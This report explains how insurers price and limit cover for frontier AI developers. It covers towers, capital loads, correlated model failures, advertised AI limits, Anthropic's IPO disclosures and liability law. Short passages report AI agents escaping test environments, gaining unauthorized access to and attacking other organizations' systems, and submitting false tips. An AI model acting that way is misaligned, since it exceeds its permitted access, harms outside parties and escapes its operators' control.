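# Insurance capacity for frontier AI developers and the pricing of their governance

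## How does an insurer decide how much risk it can take?

Insurance is a contract in which the buyer pays a small, certain sum (the premium) and the insurer promises to pay for a larger, uncertain loss. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, need insurance against lawsuits, accidents and attacks. How much they can buy depends on insurance capacity, which is the total amount that insurers, and the reinsurers who insure them, are willing and able to risk on a given type of loss. Capacity already seems to be short for these companies. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy enough cover because their multibillion-dollar lawsuits deter insurers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one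 of several start-ups that help to price and provide AI cover. People with similar commercial interests wrote much of the literature on this subject, so their claims need independent support where any exists.

The price of cover matters as well as the amount. An insurer would like to charge a careful company less than a careless one, if it can tell them apart. For a frontier developer, care means governance: how the company tests, secures and monitors its models, and who has the power to stop a release. It is not yet clear whether insurers could price governance, or whether developers would then behave differently. Insurers would use old methods, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

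### One policy, from application to claim

A hypothetical company sells drug-dosing software to 200 hospitals. A faulty update could harm patients, whose families would sue, so the company asks a broker to find it liability insurance. The broker sends an application to several insurers. At each insurer, an underwriter, who decides which risks to accept and on what terms, asks about revenue, past claims, testing and who signs off on updates, then declines or makes an offer.

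The company agrees to bear the first $5 million of any loss itself, which is called its retention. Insurer A will pay up to the next $10 million, which is the limit of its policy. The company wants more protection, but A does not want a bigger share, so the broker stacks two policies on top, from insurers B and C. The stack is called a tower, and each policy in it is a layer. After the bad update, the company settles the lawsuits for $33 million.

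| Layer | Who bears it | Size of layer | Share of the $33 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | The company | First $5 million | $5 million |
| First policy | Insurer A | Next $10 million | $10 million |
| Second policy | Insurer B | Next $15 million | $15 million |
| Third policy | Insurer C | Next $25 million | $3 million |

Had the settlement come to $70 million, the company would have owed another $15 million above the top of the tower.

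B may not bear its whole $15 million either. If it has bought reinsurance for $10 million of losses above the first $5 million, it pays $5 million of this claim and the reinsurer pays the other $10 million. Reinsurance also has a limit. *Insurability Conditions and the Supply of Coverage* (Kunreuther, 1998), a study of natural disasters, gives the example of an insurer that bears the first $50 million of losses from a disaster while its reinsurer bears the next $50 million. The insurer also bears any losses above $100 million.

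Claims adjusters check a policy's wording before the insurer pays. Affirmative cover names the loss expressly. In 1938, for example, US insurers added smoke damage to a standard supplement to their fire policies. An exclusion removes a loss from cover, as ordinary American home policies do with floods. Cover is silent when the wording neither names nor excludes the loss. A shop's liability policy written before delivery drones existed may cover injuries to passers-by without mentioning drones. If the shop's drone then injures a passer-by, the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced.

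The dosing company's policy belongs to one of several types, and most large firms buy more than one:

- Property insurance pays for damage to the policyholder's own buildings and goods.
- Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others whom it has harmed, typically along with the cost of its lawyers.
- Cyber insurance covers the consequences of data breaches, ransomware and network outages.
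- Professional insurance, also known as errors and omissions, is liability cover for mistakes in a firm's services, with a version for technology products that would suit the dosing company.
- Directors' and officers' insurance protects the people who run a company, and often the company itself, against claims of mismanagement or misleading disclosure.

### What goes into the premium

For a common risk, the first step is division. In Kunreuther's example, 100,000 wood-frame houses suffer $20 million of fire damage in a year, so the average loss is $200 a house, and an insurer with nothing better to go on starts from there. For a rare or new risk nobody has such a record, and the underwriter has to build the figure out of parts:

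$$\text{expected loss} = \text{probability} \times \text{severity} \times \text{exposure}$$

$$\text{premium} = \frac{\text{expected loss} + \text{expenses} + \text{capital load}}{1 - \text{profit margin}}$$

Exposure is the amount of the risky activity, which for insurer A is 200 hospitals. Suppose each has a 1-in-5,000 chance a year of producing a claim big enough to reach A's layer, and A would then pay $5 million on average. The expected loss is 200 × 1/5,000 × $5 million, or $200,000 a year. Commissions, staff and claims handling add $60,000. A must also set aside some of its owners' money for years when claims are far above average. If it sets aside $1.5 million for this policy and the owners want 8% a year for leaving it there, the capital load is $120,000. The three items total $380,000. To make a profit margin of 5%, A divides that total by 0.95 and charges $400,000. Underwriters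 often quote this as a rate on line, which is the premium divided by the limit. Here it is $400,000 divided by $10 million, or 4%.

Only half of that price is expected loss. Now suppose one flaw could hit many of A's software customers in the same week, so A has to set aside $7.5 million for the policy. The expected loss and expenses stay the same, but the capital load rises to $600,000 and the premium to about $905,000.

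Actuaries have priced volatility in this way for decades. *Risk Loads for Insurers*, an actuarial paper, compares two policies with the same expected loss of $1,000 and adds to each a charge of 0.5% of a measure of its volatility. The resulting prices are $1,050 and $1,158. These are consistent with a 1-in-100 chance of losing $100,000 on the first policy and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million on the second, if volatility is measured by the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average).

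Insurers also charge more for risks they understand poorly, and this surcharge is called the ambiguity load. Kunreuther reports a survey in which he and colleagues asked underwriters to price earthquake cover for a factory. Where experts disagreed about both the probability and the size of the loss, the underwriters wanted 1.43 to 1.77 times the premium for a well-understood risk. The survey went to 896 underwriters, but these ratios rest on 54 answers, with six in the smallest group, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. An AI developer applying for cover could in principle reduce the ambiguity load by supplying better information, without becoming any safer.

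*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for AI with the same basic structure. It multiplies probability, severity and exposure, adjusts the result for the design of the AI system, the sector that uses it and the chance of many simultaneous claims, and divides by one minus the profit margin. (Trout is again the lead author, and several coauthors work for insurers, brokers and AI companies.) The formula has no separate term for expenses, which is reasonable for a sketch. The paper's more useful suggestion is to measure exposure by how much AI a customer runs, for instance by counting its requests to the model, rather than by revenue or company size, which insurers normally use as a stand-in.

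### Why capacity runs out

An insurer pays ordinary claims out of its reserves, the money set aside for what it expects to owe. It holds capital for years when reserves aren't enough, and European law sets the minimum. Under the rule in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, published by the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, an insurer must hold enough capital to absorb its unexpected losses over one year with 99.5% confidence. *Solvency Risks*, from the Austrian regulator FMA, describes this threshold as the annual loss to expect on average once every 200 years.

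The amount of capital an insurer needs depends heavily on whether losses happen together. Suppose it covers 1,000 houses worth $100,000 each, and each has a 1% chance of burning down in a given year. The insurer expects ten fires and $1 million in claims a year. If the fires are independent, a 1-in-200 year brings about 19 of them, so the insurer needs $900,000 of capital beyond the expected $1 million. If the houses are instead all in one valley, and the risk is a flood with a 1% chance each year of destroying them all, the expected loss is still $1 million, but a 1-in-200 year costs $100 million. The insurer then needs $99 million beyond the expected claims, which is 110 times as much capital.

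The percentile also leaves out rarer events, such as a flood that comes once in 1,000 years, which lies beyond the 99.5% mark but would still ruin the insurer. An insurer can limit some of these losses by capping how much any single event can cost it. Kunreuther defines an insurer's capacity as such a cap, the largest total loss that it will accept from one disaster, and gives the example of a $250 million ceiling for one earthquake zone. Managers set the figure by looking at the company's capital, its earnings from other business and the reinsurance it has bought.

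Lloyd's, the London insurance market, sets formal limits on risk. Policies there are written by groups of investors called syndicates, and each syndicate must estimate its losses in a set of prescribed disasters. If a syndicate has its own risk model, then before reinsurance its loss in most of these scenarios must stay below 80% of the sum of its assessed capital and forecast profit. After reinsurance, the loss must stay below 30% of that sum. The gap between the two limits shows how much of the risk a syndicate is willing to take depends on reinsurers, who have limits of their own.

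The total amount that all these companies will put at stake is limited, even for hurricanes. Kunreuther cites an estimate by Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, that at the end of 1997 a single insurance program could realistically get about $500 million of traditional catastrophe reinsurance and about another $500 million from other sources. The total changes over time. Reinsurers pulled back after Hurricanes Andrew and Iniki in 1992, and then between June 1993 and January 1994 investors founded eight new catastrophe reinsurers with a combined $4.8 billion.

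A company that cannot get what it wants from outside insurers can own an insurer itself. If a supermarket chain pays premiums to its own subsidiary, and the subsidiary pays for the chain's crashed trucks, the subsidiary is a pure captive. The money stays within the group, so this is self-insurance with better bookkeeping. Trout names Google and Microsoft among the large companies that have a pure captive. In a mutual, the policyholders jointly own the insurer and share one another's losses. New England's textile mills insured themselves against fire this way in the nineteenth century.

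### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers may refuse a risk even when they have plenty of capital. According to Kunreuther, an insurer will offer cover only if it can estimate how often a loss will happen and how large it will be, and can set a premium for each customer or class of customers. Trout and colleagues list more conditions: there should be many similar, independent exposures, losses should be accidental and have a definite time, cause and amount, the chance of loss should be calculable, and the premium should be affordable. They treat insurability as a matter of degree, which fits the history better than a yes-or-no test. Baruch Berliner's 1982 criteria, a standard reference, add that the largest possible loss must be within the insurer's capacity, and that law and public policy must allow the contract.

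Setting a premium for each customer is hard because customers know things about themselves that insurers don't. Suppose half of all homes have a 10% chance of a $100 loss, the other half have a 30% chance, and the insurer can't tell them apart. It charges everyone the average expected loss, $20. Owners of the safer homes expect to lose only $10, so most of them don't buy. Owners of the riskier homes expect to lose $30, so they buy, and the insurer loses an average of $10 on each policy it sells them. This problem is called adverse selection. Raising the price to $30 stops the losses but leaves the safer owners without cover.

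Moral hazard arises after the sale, when customers take less care because they are insured, as when a driver with theft insurance stops locking the car. In Kunreuther's example, the chance of a $100 loss rises from 10% to 30% once the customer has a policy, so an insurer that charged $10 loses $20 on average.

Insurers have remedies for both problems. An inspection before the sale separates good risks from bad ones, though somebody has to pay for it. A retention or a low limit leaves the customer with something to lose. These remedies don't work well enough for some risks, and flood is the standard example. Private American companies sold flood insurance in the 1890s and again in the 1920s, and both times heavy losses drove them out. The people most at risk were the ones who wanted to buy, their houses flooded at the same time, and few would pay a premium high enough to cover the claims.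 Congress set up a federal flood insurance program in 1968.

### What a frontier developer might want to insure

Trout and colleagues divide a developer's insurance needs into two parts. The first is damage to the company's own systems, data, operations and reputation, which a cyber or property policy might partly cover. The second is liability to everyone else, and the public record of such claims is growing. Families have brought wrongful-death suits over AI systems. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over false statements by its AI search feature, which the solar company says cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Copyright holders have brought cases worth billions over the material that developers used for training. If investors sued over misleading statements about a model's safety, the claim would probably fall under directors' and officers' insurance.

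There are also harms that no court has yet had to value, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, a collapse of critical infrastructure, or an AI system that escapes its operators' control. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. Most of their proposals concern the thousands of businesses that build on or use the models. Insurers can pool risk across that many customers, but there are perhaps only a dozen frontier developers.

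## How much AI cover can frontier developers buy, and what should it be compared with?

The best-known figure for a frontier developer's AI cover is $300 million, and it may be too high. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to that amount for emerging AI risks through Aon, one of the largest insurance brokers. According to Dey's summary for Reuters, the newspaper's sources disagreed on the amount, and one said it was significantly lower, but all said it fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI could face. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and OpenAI and Aon did not immediately respond to its questions. Semafor and Econofact have also written about the problem, but both rely on the Financial Times, so all three accounts depend on the same few sources.

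Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, told the newspaper on the record that insurers broadly lack "enough capacity for (model) providers." Aon earns money by arranging cover, but as a broker it also learns quickly when insurers turn a client down. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, possibly in a captive, and Anthropic was already paying part of its settlement costs itself, neither of which involves an outside insurer.

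### The limits that insurers advertise

Several insurers publish the limits of their AI-specific policies. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. That figure comes from a company spokesman in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026. Armilla, a start-up that writes policies on behalf of Lloyd's underwriters, raised its limit to $25 million per organization in January (Armilla, 2026). Testudo, a British AI insurer that also works with Lloyd's, raised its limit to $9.25 million per customer in March, according to FinTech Global's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m*. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also has backing from the Lloyd's market.

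| Cover | Limit | Date | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks | Up to $300 million | October 2025 | Unnamed people, one of whom said it was much lower |
| Munich Re | Up to $50 million | Autumn 2026 | A company spokesman |
| Armilla | Up to $25 million | January 2026 | The company |
| Testudo | $9.25 million | March 2026 | The trade press |

None of these policies is big enough to account for $300 million. If that figure is right, OpenAI's broker probably built a tower from many layers, or persuaded insurers to add AI to larger policies of another type. A developer couldn't just buy every policy on the list and add up the limits. Three of the start-ups depend on Lloyd's, and a syndicate that already has a share in one policy may not want to insure the same developer under another.

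Armilla and Testudo also sell mainly to businesses that use AI, and their terms reflect this. Armilla's product page gives a second limit of $5 million per model, so a customer would need losses on five models to collect the full $25 million. That may suit a hospital group with a dozen AI tools from different suppliers. But if one flaw in a frontier developer's main model led to a thousand lawsuits, the same terms would pay at most $5 million in total.

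A policy's wording matters as much as its limit. Armilla covers claims over a model's output, such as defamation or leaked trade secrets, as well as agents' mistakes, damage to other people's property and some regulatory investigations. In a separate arrangement with the insurer Chaucer, Armilla offers $25 million or more for AI liability alongside $10 million for cyber losses, so that AI claims do not use up the cyber limit. The law firm Hunton's article *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes narrower policies, including some that cover only a named model used for its declared purpose and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer cannot explain. The second restriction would be a serious problem for frontier developers, who cannot fully explain their models' behavior. Anthropic also tells investors that developers "cannot fully control any given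 output or behavior" of their models.

Frontier developers also hold the ordinary policies of any large company, such as general liability and cyber insurance, and some of these may cover AI losses silently, meaning without mentioning them. The Hindustan Times article reports Aon's estimate that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers now cover is silent. OpenAI's $300 million may therefore be more than its affirmative cover but less than it could claim across all its policies. Silent cover is unreliable, though. Hunton cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 US states by mid-2026. An insurer that files an exclusion can choose whether to use it, so the count does not show how many customers have lost cover.

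### What Anthropic disclosed about its insurance

Anthropic became the first frontier developer to sell shares to the public in November 2026. American law required it to describe its risks to investors first, which it began to do in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26. National Law Review quotes its warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have enough capacity or expertise for a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic adds that it may be unable to buy some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

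This warning is useful because it doesn't come from someone selling AI insurance, but it is weak evidence about the size of the gap. Investors can sue a company that hides a material risk, so its lawyers list every risk they can think of, and this warning includes no estimate of the possible loss or of Anthropic's cover. It also concerns a catastrophe. The insurance industry might be able to pay for a bad year of lawsuits even if it could not pay for the collapse of a power grid.

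Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports some more concrete disclosures. Insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which supports what the Financial Times had reported a year earlier. Anthropic's directors' and officers' insurance is becoming more expensive. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. If a developer gives a software company such an indemnity for lawsuits over a model's output, and the software company loses a $2 billion case, the developer owes the $2 billion, however little the software company paid for the model.

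### Computing commitments are the wrong comparison

To show how small AI cover is, people often compare it with what developers have promised to spend on computing. Anthropic's commitments grew quickly in the months before its listing. A September draft of its prospectus reportedly put them at $518 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the October filing, puts them at roughly $800 billion. By the November amendment, the total was $895.4 billion as of September 30, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, or nearly $900 billion, according to Reuters in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*.

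These totals depend on which contracts they include. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, found about $450 billion of cloud computing agreements in the October document, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. Under these agreements, Anthropic owes Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion even if it doesn't use the computers. The larger totals also include other purchases and leases, so some of the apparent growth between September and November may come from differences in what each figure covers.

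OpenAI has no prospectus to consult. It does not plan to go public before 2027, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Its compute plan, reportedly worth $856 billion, is a less certain figure than Anthropic's signed commitments, but it does allow a comparison within one company:

$$\frac{\$300\text{ million}}{\$856\text{ billion}} \approx 0.035\%$$

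That is 35 cents of AI cover for every $1,000 of planned spending on computing, but this ratio is almost no help in judging whether OpenAI has enough insurance.

A purchase commitment is a debt to a supplier. If Anthropic fails to pay Google, Google loses money, and banks and bond investors routinely price that kind of credit risk. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade. What a developer owes to people it has harmed is a separate amount, and either amount can change without the other. Anthropic's commitments rose by 73% between the September and November figures. If it had held a fixed amount of AI cover throughout, the ratio of cover to commitments would have fallen by about two-fifths, even though signing a contract for chips in 2035 doesn't increase the harm a developer causes in 2026.

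The insurance and the commitments also cover different periods. Companies usually buy liability insurance one year at a time. A little over $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due within 12 months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and the payments continue until 2045. Dividing one year's insurance by almost two decades of payments makes the cover look smaller than it is.

Data centers need a lot of insurance, but their owners buy it. If a fire destroys a building that Anthropic rents from Google, Google's property policy covers the building and the computers. Anthropic may lose sales while it looks for replacements, so it needs business-interruption cover, which replaces income during a shutdown. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that war, terrorism or natural disasters could exhaust that cover too. Anthropic would be losing its own income, and the size of that loss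 has little to do with the size of a 20-year contract.

More computing usually means more people using a developer's models, and more use means more chances to cause harm. It would therefore be better to compare cover directly with usage, which Trout and colleagues suggest as a measure of exposure. Revenue is a cruder measure, but it is public and covers a definite period. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $4.58 billion in the whole of 2025, so a limit its managers chose at the end of 2025 would have suited a far smaller business.

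Commitments also matter if a developer goes bankrupt, because suppliers with unpaid contracts would compete with injured people for the remaining money. Large noncancelable contracts make it more likely that victims would not be fully compensated, which makes insurance more valuable to them. But an underwriter can't use the size of those contracts to estimate how much harm the models will do.

### How large could the liability be?

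The natural comparison for liability cover is the amount a developer might have to pay, but very little is known about that amount. The firmest number is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with a group of authors, which a federal judge in California preliminarily approved in September 2025. It is a limited guide to future AI claims because the case was about copying books, while most of the policies on sale cover harm that a model causes when someone uses it. A copyright case also ends with a fairly clear count of works and a price for each, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate damages when a model breaks into a bank.

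Other claims have no dollar value yet. The Hindustan Times article mentions chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicides and murders, and an agent that submitted false tips about unsolved killings. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, in sessions of about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has sent Anthropic an investigative demand. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post, but Moody's Analytics, a risk-analysis firm, thinks it may help AI companies less because their models contribute materially to the content.

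Insurers that specialize in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers' potential liabilities run into tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars. They gave no method, and they have an interest in high estimates because worried customers are more likely to buy cover. They also need backing from reinsurers, though, and talk of $100 billion losses won't help them get it. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of Testudo, said the biggest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that this much "just doesn't exist on planet Earth." Testudo's own limit is less than $10 million. His claim about supply fits what Aon and Anthropic have said, but the one about demand is harder to check, because a developer that says it wants billions of dollars of cover may not have seen the premium.

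The choice of comparison changes the result enormously:

| What the $300 million is compared with | Amount | Cover as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported compute plan | $856 billion | 0.035% |
| A liability of $100 billion | $100 billion | 0.3% |
| A liability of $10 billion | $10 billion | 3% |
| A settlement the size of Anthropic's | $1.5 billion | 20% |

OpenAI's cover would fall short in every row, and by more if the source who gave a lower figure is right. It would pay a fifth of a large settlement but only a few ten-thousandths of a computing bill. The two liability rows in the middle are the most relevant to a serious accident but the least reliable, because they are based on the specialists' unexplained range.

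How much insurance a company should buy depends on how much it could pay itself, as well as on its possible liability. Anthropic's ability to pay claims has grown much faster than the insurance market for AI. When the Financial Times wrote about its insurance in 2025, the company had raised $32 billion in total. At the end of June 2026 it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the $1.5 billion settlement is about 1% of that. It then went public, selling about 956 million new shares at $83 each for some $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026), and raised another $26 billion in a private sale.

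A hypothetical developer has $130 billion in cash and $300 million of AI cover. If it loses a $20 billion case, its insurers pay 1.5% of the bill, but it has enough cash to pay the victims in full without them. If it owes $200 billion, the cash and the cover together fall almost $70 billion short, and raising the cover to $5 billion would still leave a shortfall of $65 billion. For a developer this rich, a few hundred million dollars of insurance has little effect on whether victims are paid, though it might matter a great deal to a smaller competitor with $2 billion in the bank.

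Rich developers have another reason to buy cover. According to the Hindustan Times article, insurers sell them specialty policies partly as a way to reassure nervous regulators and investors. Before agreeing to a policy, an insurer often simulates how often a model makes errors, and offering cover shows that the insurer is prepared to lose its own money if its assessment is wrong. A $50 million policy could therefore be worth buying for the reassurance even if the company could easily absorb a $50 million loss. How much reassurance it gives should depend on what the insurer examined and which losses the policy excludes.

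### Why data centers attract more insurance

Insurers are offering far more cover for the data centers that run AI models. Aon (2026) added $1 billion to its data-center program in April, taking it to $3.5 billion, and extended it from construction to operating sites. By July it had raised the total to $5 billion. FM, a commercial property insurer, has raised its cover for data-center owners from $2 billion to $5 billion, and the broker Marsh now offers $2.7 billion through its Nimbus facility, according to Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers react to data center boom*. Each of the $5 billion programs is 100 times the size of Munich Re's AI limit and about 17 times OpenAI's reported cover.

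A single site may not be able to buy the full $12.7 billion from the three programs, because insurers and reinsurers may take part in more than one and each limits what it can lose at a single location. The figures also come from firms advertising for business. But those firms would have trouble advertising $5 billion if insurers weren't willing to provide something close to it, and nobody is advertising $5 billion for AI liability.

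A data center is expensive, but insurers are familiar with much of the risk. The owner has invoices for the servers and cooling equipment, so an underwriter can work out what a fire would cost. Engineers can inspect the wiring before the insurer agrees to cover the site, and insurers have covered building fires for centuries. Fires at distant sites are also independent of each other, unlike claims over a flaw in a widely used model.

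Insurance Business' *Aon raises data center insurance program to $3.5 billion* also cites estimates that data centers could bring insurers up to $10 billion in new premiums in 2026. Aon calls them "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity." Owners keep building campuses, and each needs cover for construction, for equipment in transit and then for years of operation. An insurer that learns to price one site can use most of that knowledge on the next, while one that spends a year learning to assess frontier developers has few customers from whom to recover the cost.

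Even so, data centers are straining the market. *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* puts the insurable value of the largest sites at $20 billion to $30 billion each, and S&P Global, which published it, expects that insurers will be unable to cover them fully. A $5 billion program would cover between a sixth and a quarter of such a site's value. An owner may not need to insure the whole value, because most fires stop at one building, but an earthquake or a tornado might damage several. S&P also worries about how much value sits in one place and how many insured companies depend on it. These accumulation problems arise even though insurers understand this type of property well.

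## Why do insurers offer so little?

Insurers can evidently provide $5 billion for a data-center program, so a general shortage of money doesn't explain the small limits for AI liability. People in the industry blame the small number of frontier developers, the dependence of thousands of businesses on the same few models, the growing size of the worst losses, the speed of technological change, and courts that have yet to settle who pays. Some of these explanations have much better evidence than others, and all of them assume that developers would buy more insurance if it were available.

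### Too few developers to pool

Suppose each of twelve frontier developers has an independent 5% chance a year of a claim that uses up its $300 million tower. Insurers expect to pay $180 million a year. In a 1-in-200 year, three developers claim and insurers pay $900 million, so they need $720 million of capital beyond the expected claims. If 1,200 smaller companies each bought $3 million of cover instead, with the same independent 5% chance of a full claim, insurers would still expect to pay $180 million a year. But they would pay only about $240 million in a 1-in-200 year, so they would need about $60 million of capital beyond the expected claims.

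Insuring the developers takes twelve times as much capital as insuring the smaller companies, but this raises the price only modestly. If the insurers' owners want 8% a year on their capital, the developers pay about $238 million in total before expenses, 29% more than the roughly $185 million the smaller companies pay. A difference of that size is hardly a reason to refuse the business. An insurer also doesn't need other AI developers to balance the risk. A lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't depend on a hurricane in Florida, so a large insurer can hold one developer's policy among thousands of unrelated ones.

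Aon's Kevin Kalinich seems to agree. He told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from a single company, according to *The coverage gap* in the newsletter aicentral. That is more than OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover. Having so few customers is a drawback for insurers, but it can't explain the low limits by itself.

### One model behind thousands of policies

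*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Kalinich as saying that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses." Most of those losses would fall on the developer's customers. A flaw in one model could lead hospitals, banks and employers that use it to claim on their own policies in the same week.

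Suppose an insurer sells a $10 million policy to each of 1,000 such businesses, and each business has a 1% chance a year of losing the full amount. Expected claims are $100 million a year, and if the losses are independent, a 1-in-200 year brings 19 claims and costs $190 million. Now suppose the businesses share a model, and each year there is a 1% chance that it fails in a way that causes a full loss at 40% of them. The shared failure accounts for 0.4 percentage points of each business's 1% risk, and separate accidents account for the other 0.6, so expected claims are still $100 million. But in a year when the model fails, about 404 businesses claim and the insurer owes about $4 billion.

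If the insurer holds capital up to the 99.5th percentile, and its owners again want 8%, the price follows from a short formula:

$$\text{premium before expenses} = \text{expected claims} + 8\% \times (\text{99.5th percentile} - \text{expected claims})$$

| | Independent losses | Shared failure hits 10% of policies | Shared failure hits 40% of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
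| 99.5th percentile | $190 million | $1.08 billion | $4.04 billion |
| Capital beyond expected claims | $90 million | $980 million | $3.94 billion |
| Premium before expenses | $107 million | $178 million | $415 million |

The price of one policy rises from about $107,000 in the first column to $415,000 in the last, even though no customer is more likely to claim.

The result depends heavily on the chance of the shared failure. If that chance were 0.4% a year instead of 1%, the failure would happen less than once in 200 years on average, and the 99.5th percentile would fall back to about $190 million. A $4 billion loss would still be possible, but the rule would no longer require capital for it. No expert can say whether the chance is 0.4% or 1%, yet the insurer needs more than 40 times as much capital at 1%. A cautious insurer would hold capital for the worse case or limit how many users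 of the same model it covers.

The insurer could also exclude failures of the model itself and cover only the separate accidents. Expected claims would then be $60 million and the premium before expenses about $66 million. This would remove 40% of the expected claims and 84% of the price. Trout and colleagues recommend such an exclusion for now. It makes cover affordable but leaves customers to bear the loss if the model fails.

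The argument that a flaw in a shared model could harm many businesses at once is strong in theory, but there is little direct evidence for it. Trout and colleagues write that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, a figure they take from another source. Even if it is right, it doesn't measure how many businesses one flaw would harm. Customers use different versions of a model for different tasks, and a hospital that checks every output may lose nothing from an error that ruins a less careful competitor. Shared failures have happened with ordinary software. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers across many industries, and Trout and colleagues put the US losses in the tens of billions of dollars. No AI provider is known to have caused anything comparable.

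It also explains the low limits offered to AI users better than those offered to developers. A $300 million policy sold to OpenAI can't cost the insurers more than $300 million, however many of OpenAI's customers suffer losses. But the same insurers and reinsurers may cover those customers too. A reinsurer willing to lose $500 million to one model failure has to divide that sum between the developer and everyone who uses the model.

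### Rising severity and thin data

Trout and colleagues find that AI incidents are becoming rarer relative to use, while the worst ones are becoming more serious. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company built one index of reported incidents and another of frontier AI use. From 2023 to 2025, reported incidents grew by about 100% a year and use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The evidence on severity is a series of cases. In 2022 a chatbot invented a refund policy for Air Canada, and by 2025 families were suing over deaths.

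CSIS cites 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada, $25 million for the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million claim against Google over its AI search summaries, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It concludes that an insurer has no stable average loss on which to base a premium. But these losses have little in common. Air Canada's chatbot made an error, criminals deceived Arup's staff with deepfakes of their colleagues, and Anthropic's case was about copying books. The $110 million is only what the plaintiff, Wolf River Electric, is seeking. The list is good evidence that "AI loss" is too broad a category to price, but little evidence of whether an insurer could price one kind of AI error.

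Some of the apparent rise in severity may just reflect the huge increase in use. As use brings more incidents, the largest one tends to be larger, even if the typical incident stays the same. The worst fire in a city with 1,000 fires a year will usually be worse than the worst in a town with ten.

Insurers set capital by the worst plausible loss, and events in 2026 made some bad losses more plausible. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had escaped controlled test environments and attacked other companies' systems without being instructed to (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). An underwriter could conclude that a developer's model can harm outsiders before any customer has used it, and that the developer may not be able to stop it at once. The incidents are much weaker evidence of what such harm would cost insurers.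 Nobody appears to have published a figure for insured losses from them, and Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, told investors in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" from AI in general.

The lack of claims leaves insurers with little to learn from. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no AI insurance product with a published record of how its claims had developed over time. Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company had each been selling AI liability cover for less than two policy years. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 but doesn't publish its losses on that business. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025 and reported that most answers were based on opinion rather than data, because insurers know little about how their customers use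 AI.

More years of claims may not solve the problem. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, which would mean eightfold growth during a one-year policy. Losses won't necessarily grow in proportion, but an insurer setting prices in January has no experience of the agents its customers will be running in December. Liability claims can also take years to settle, so an insurer may learn the cost of a model's mistakes only after its developer has withdrawn it. Hunton describes policies that cover a single named model, which are one way to limit this problem.

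Insurers' own surveys and the short history of the products are strong evidence that claims data are scarce. It is less clear that this scarcity forces insurers to offer so little coverage. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers had priced the risks of nuclear power remarkably accurately by the 1970s with very little data, and they argue that tests of AI systems could partly replace past claims.

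### Unsettled liability law

An insurer also needs to know when its customer will have to pay, and courts have given few answers for AI. The company that deploys a model may be liable, or the developer, or both. Air Canada had to honor a discount its chatbot invented. CSIS notes that the defendant in *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action over alleged discrimination by hiring software, deployed AI but did not develop the model. If courts usually hold the deployer liable, developers will need less insurance and their customers will need more. Families who sue developers directly over a death are asking courts to hold the developer liable instead.

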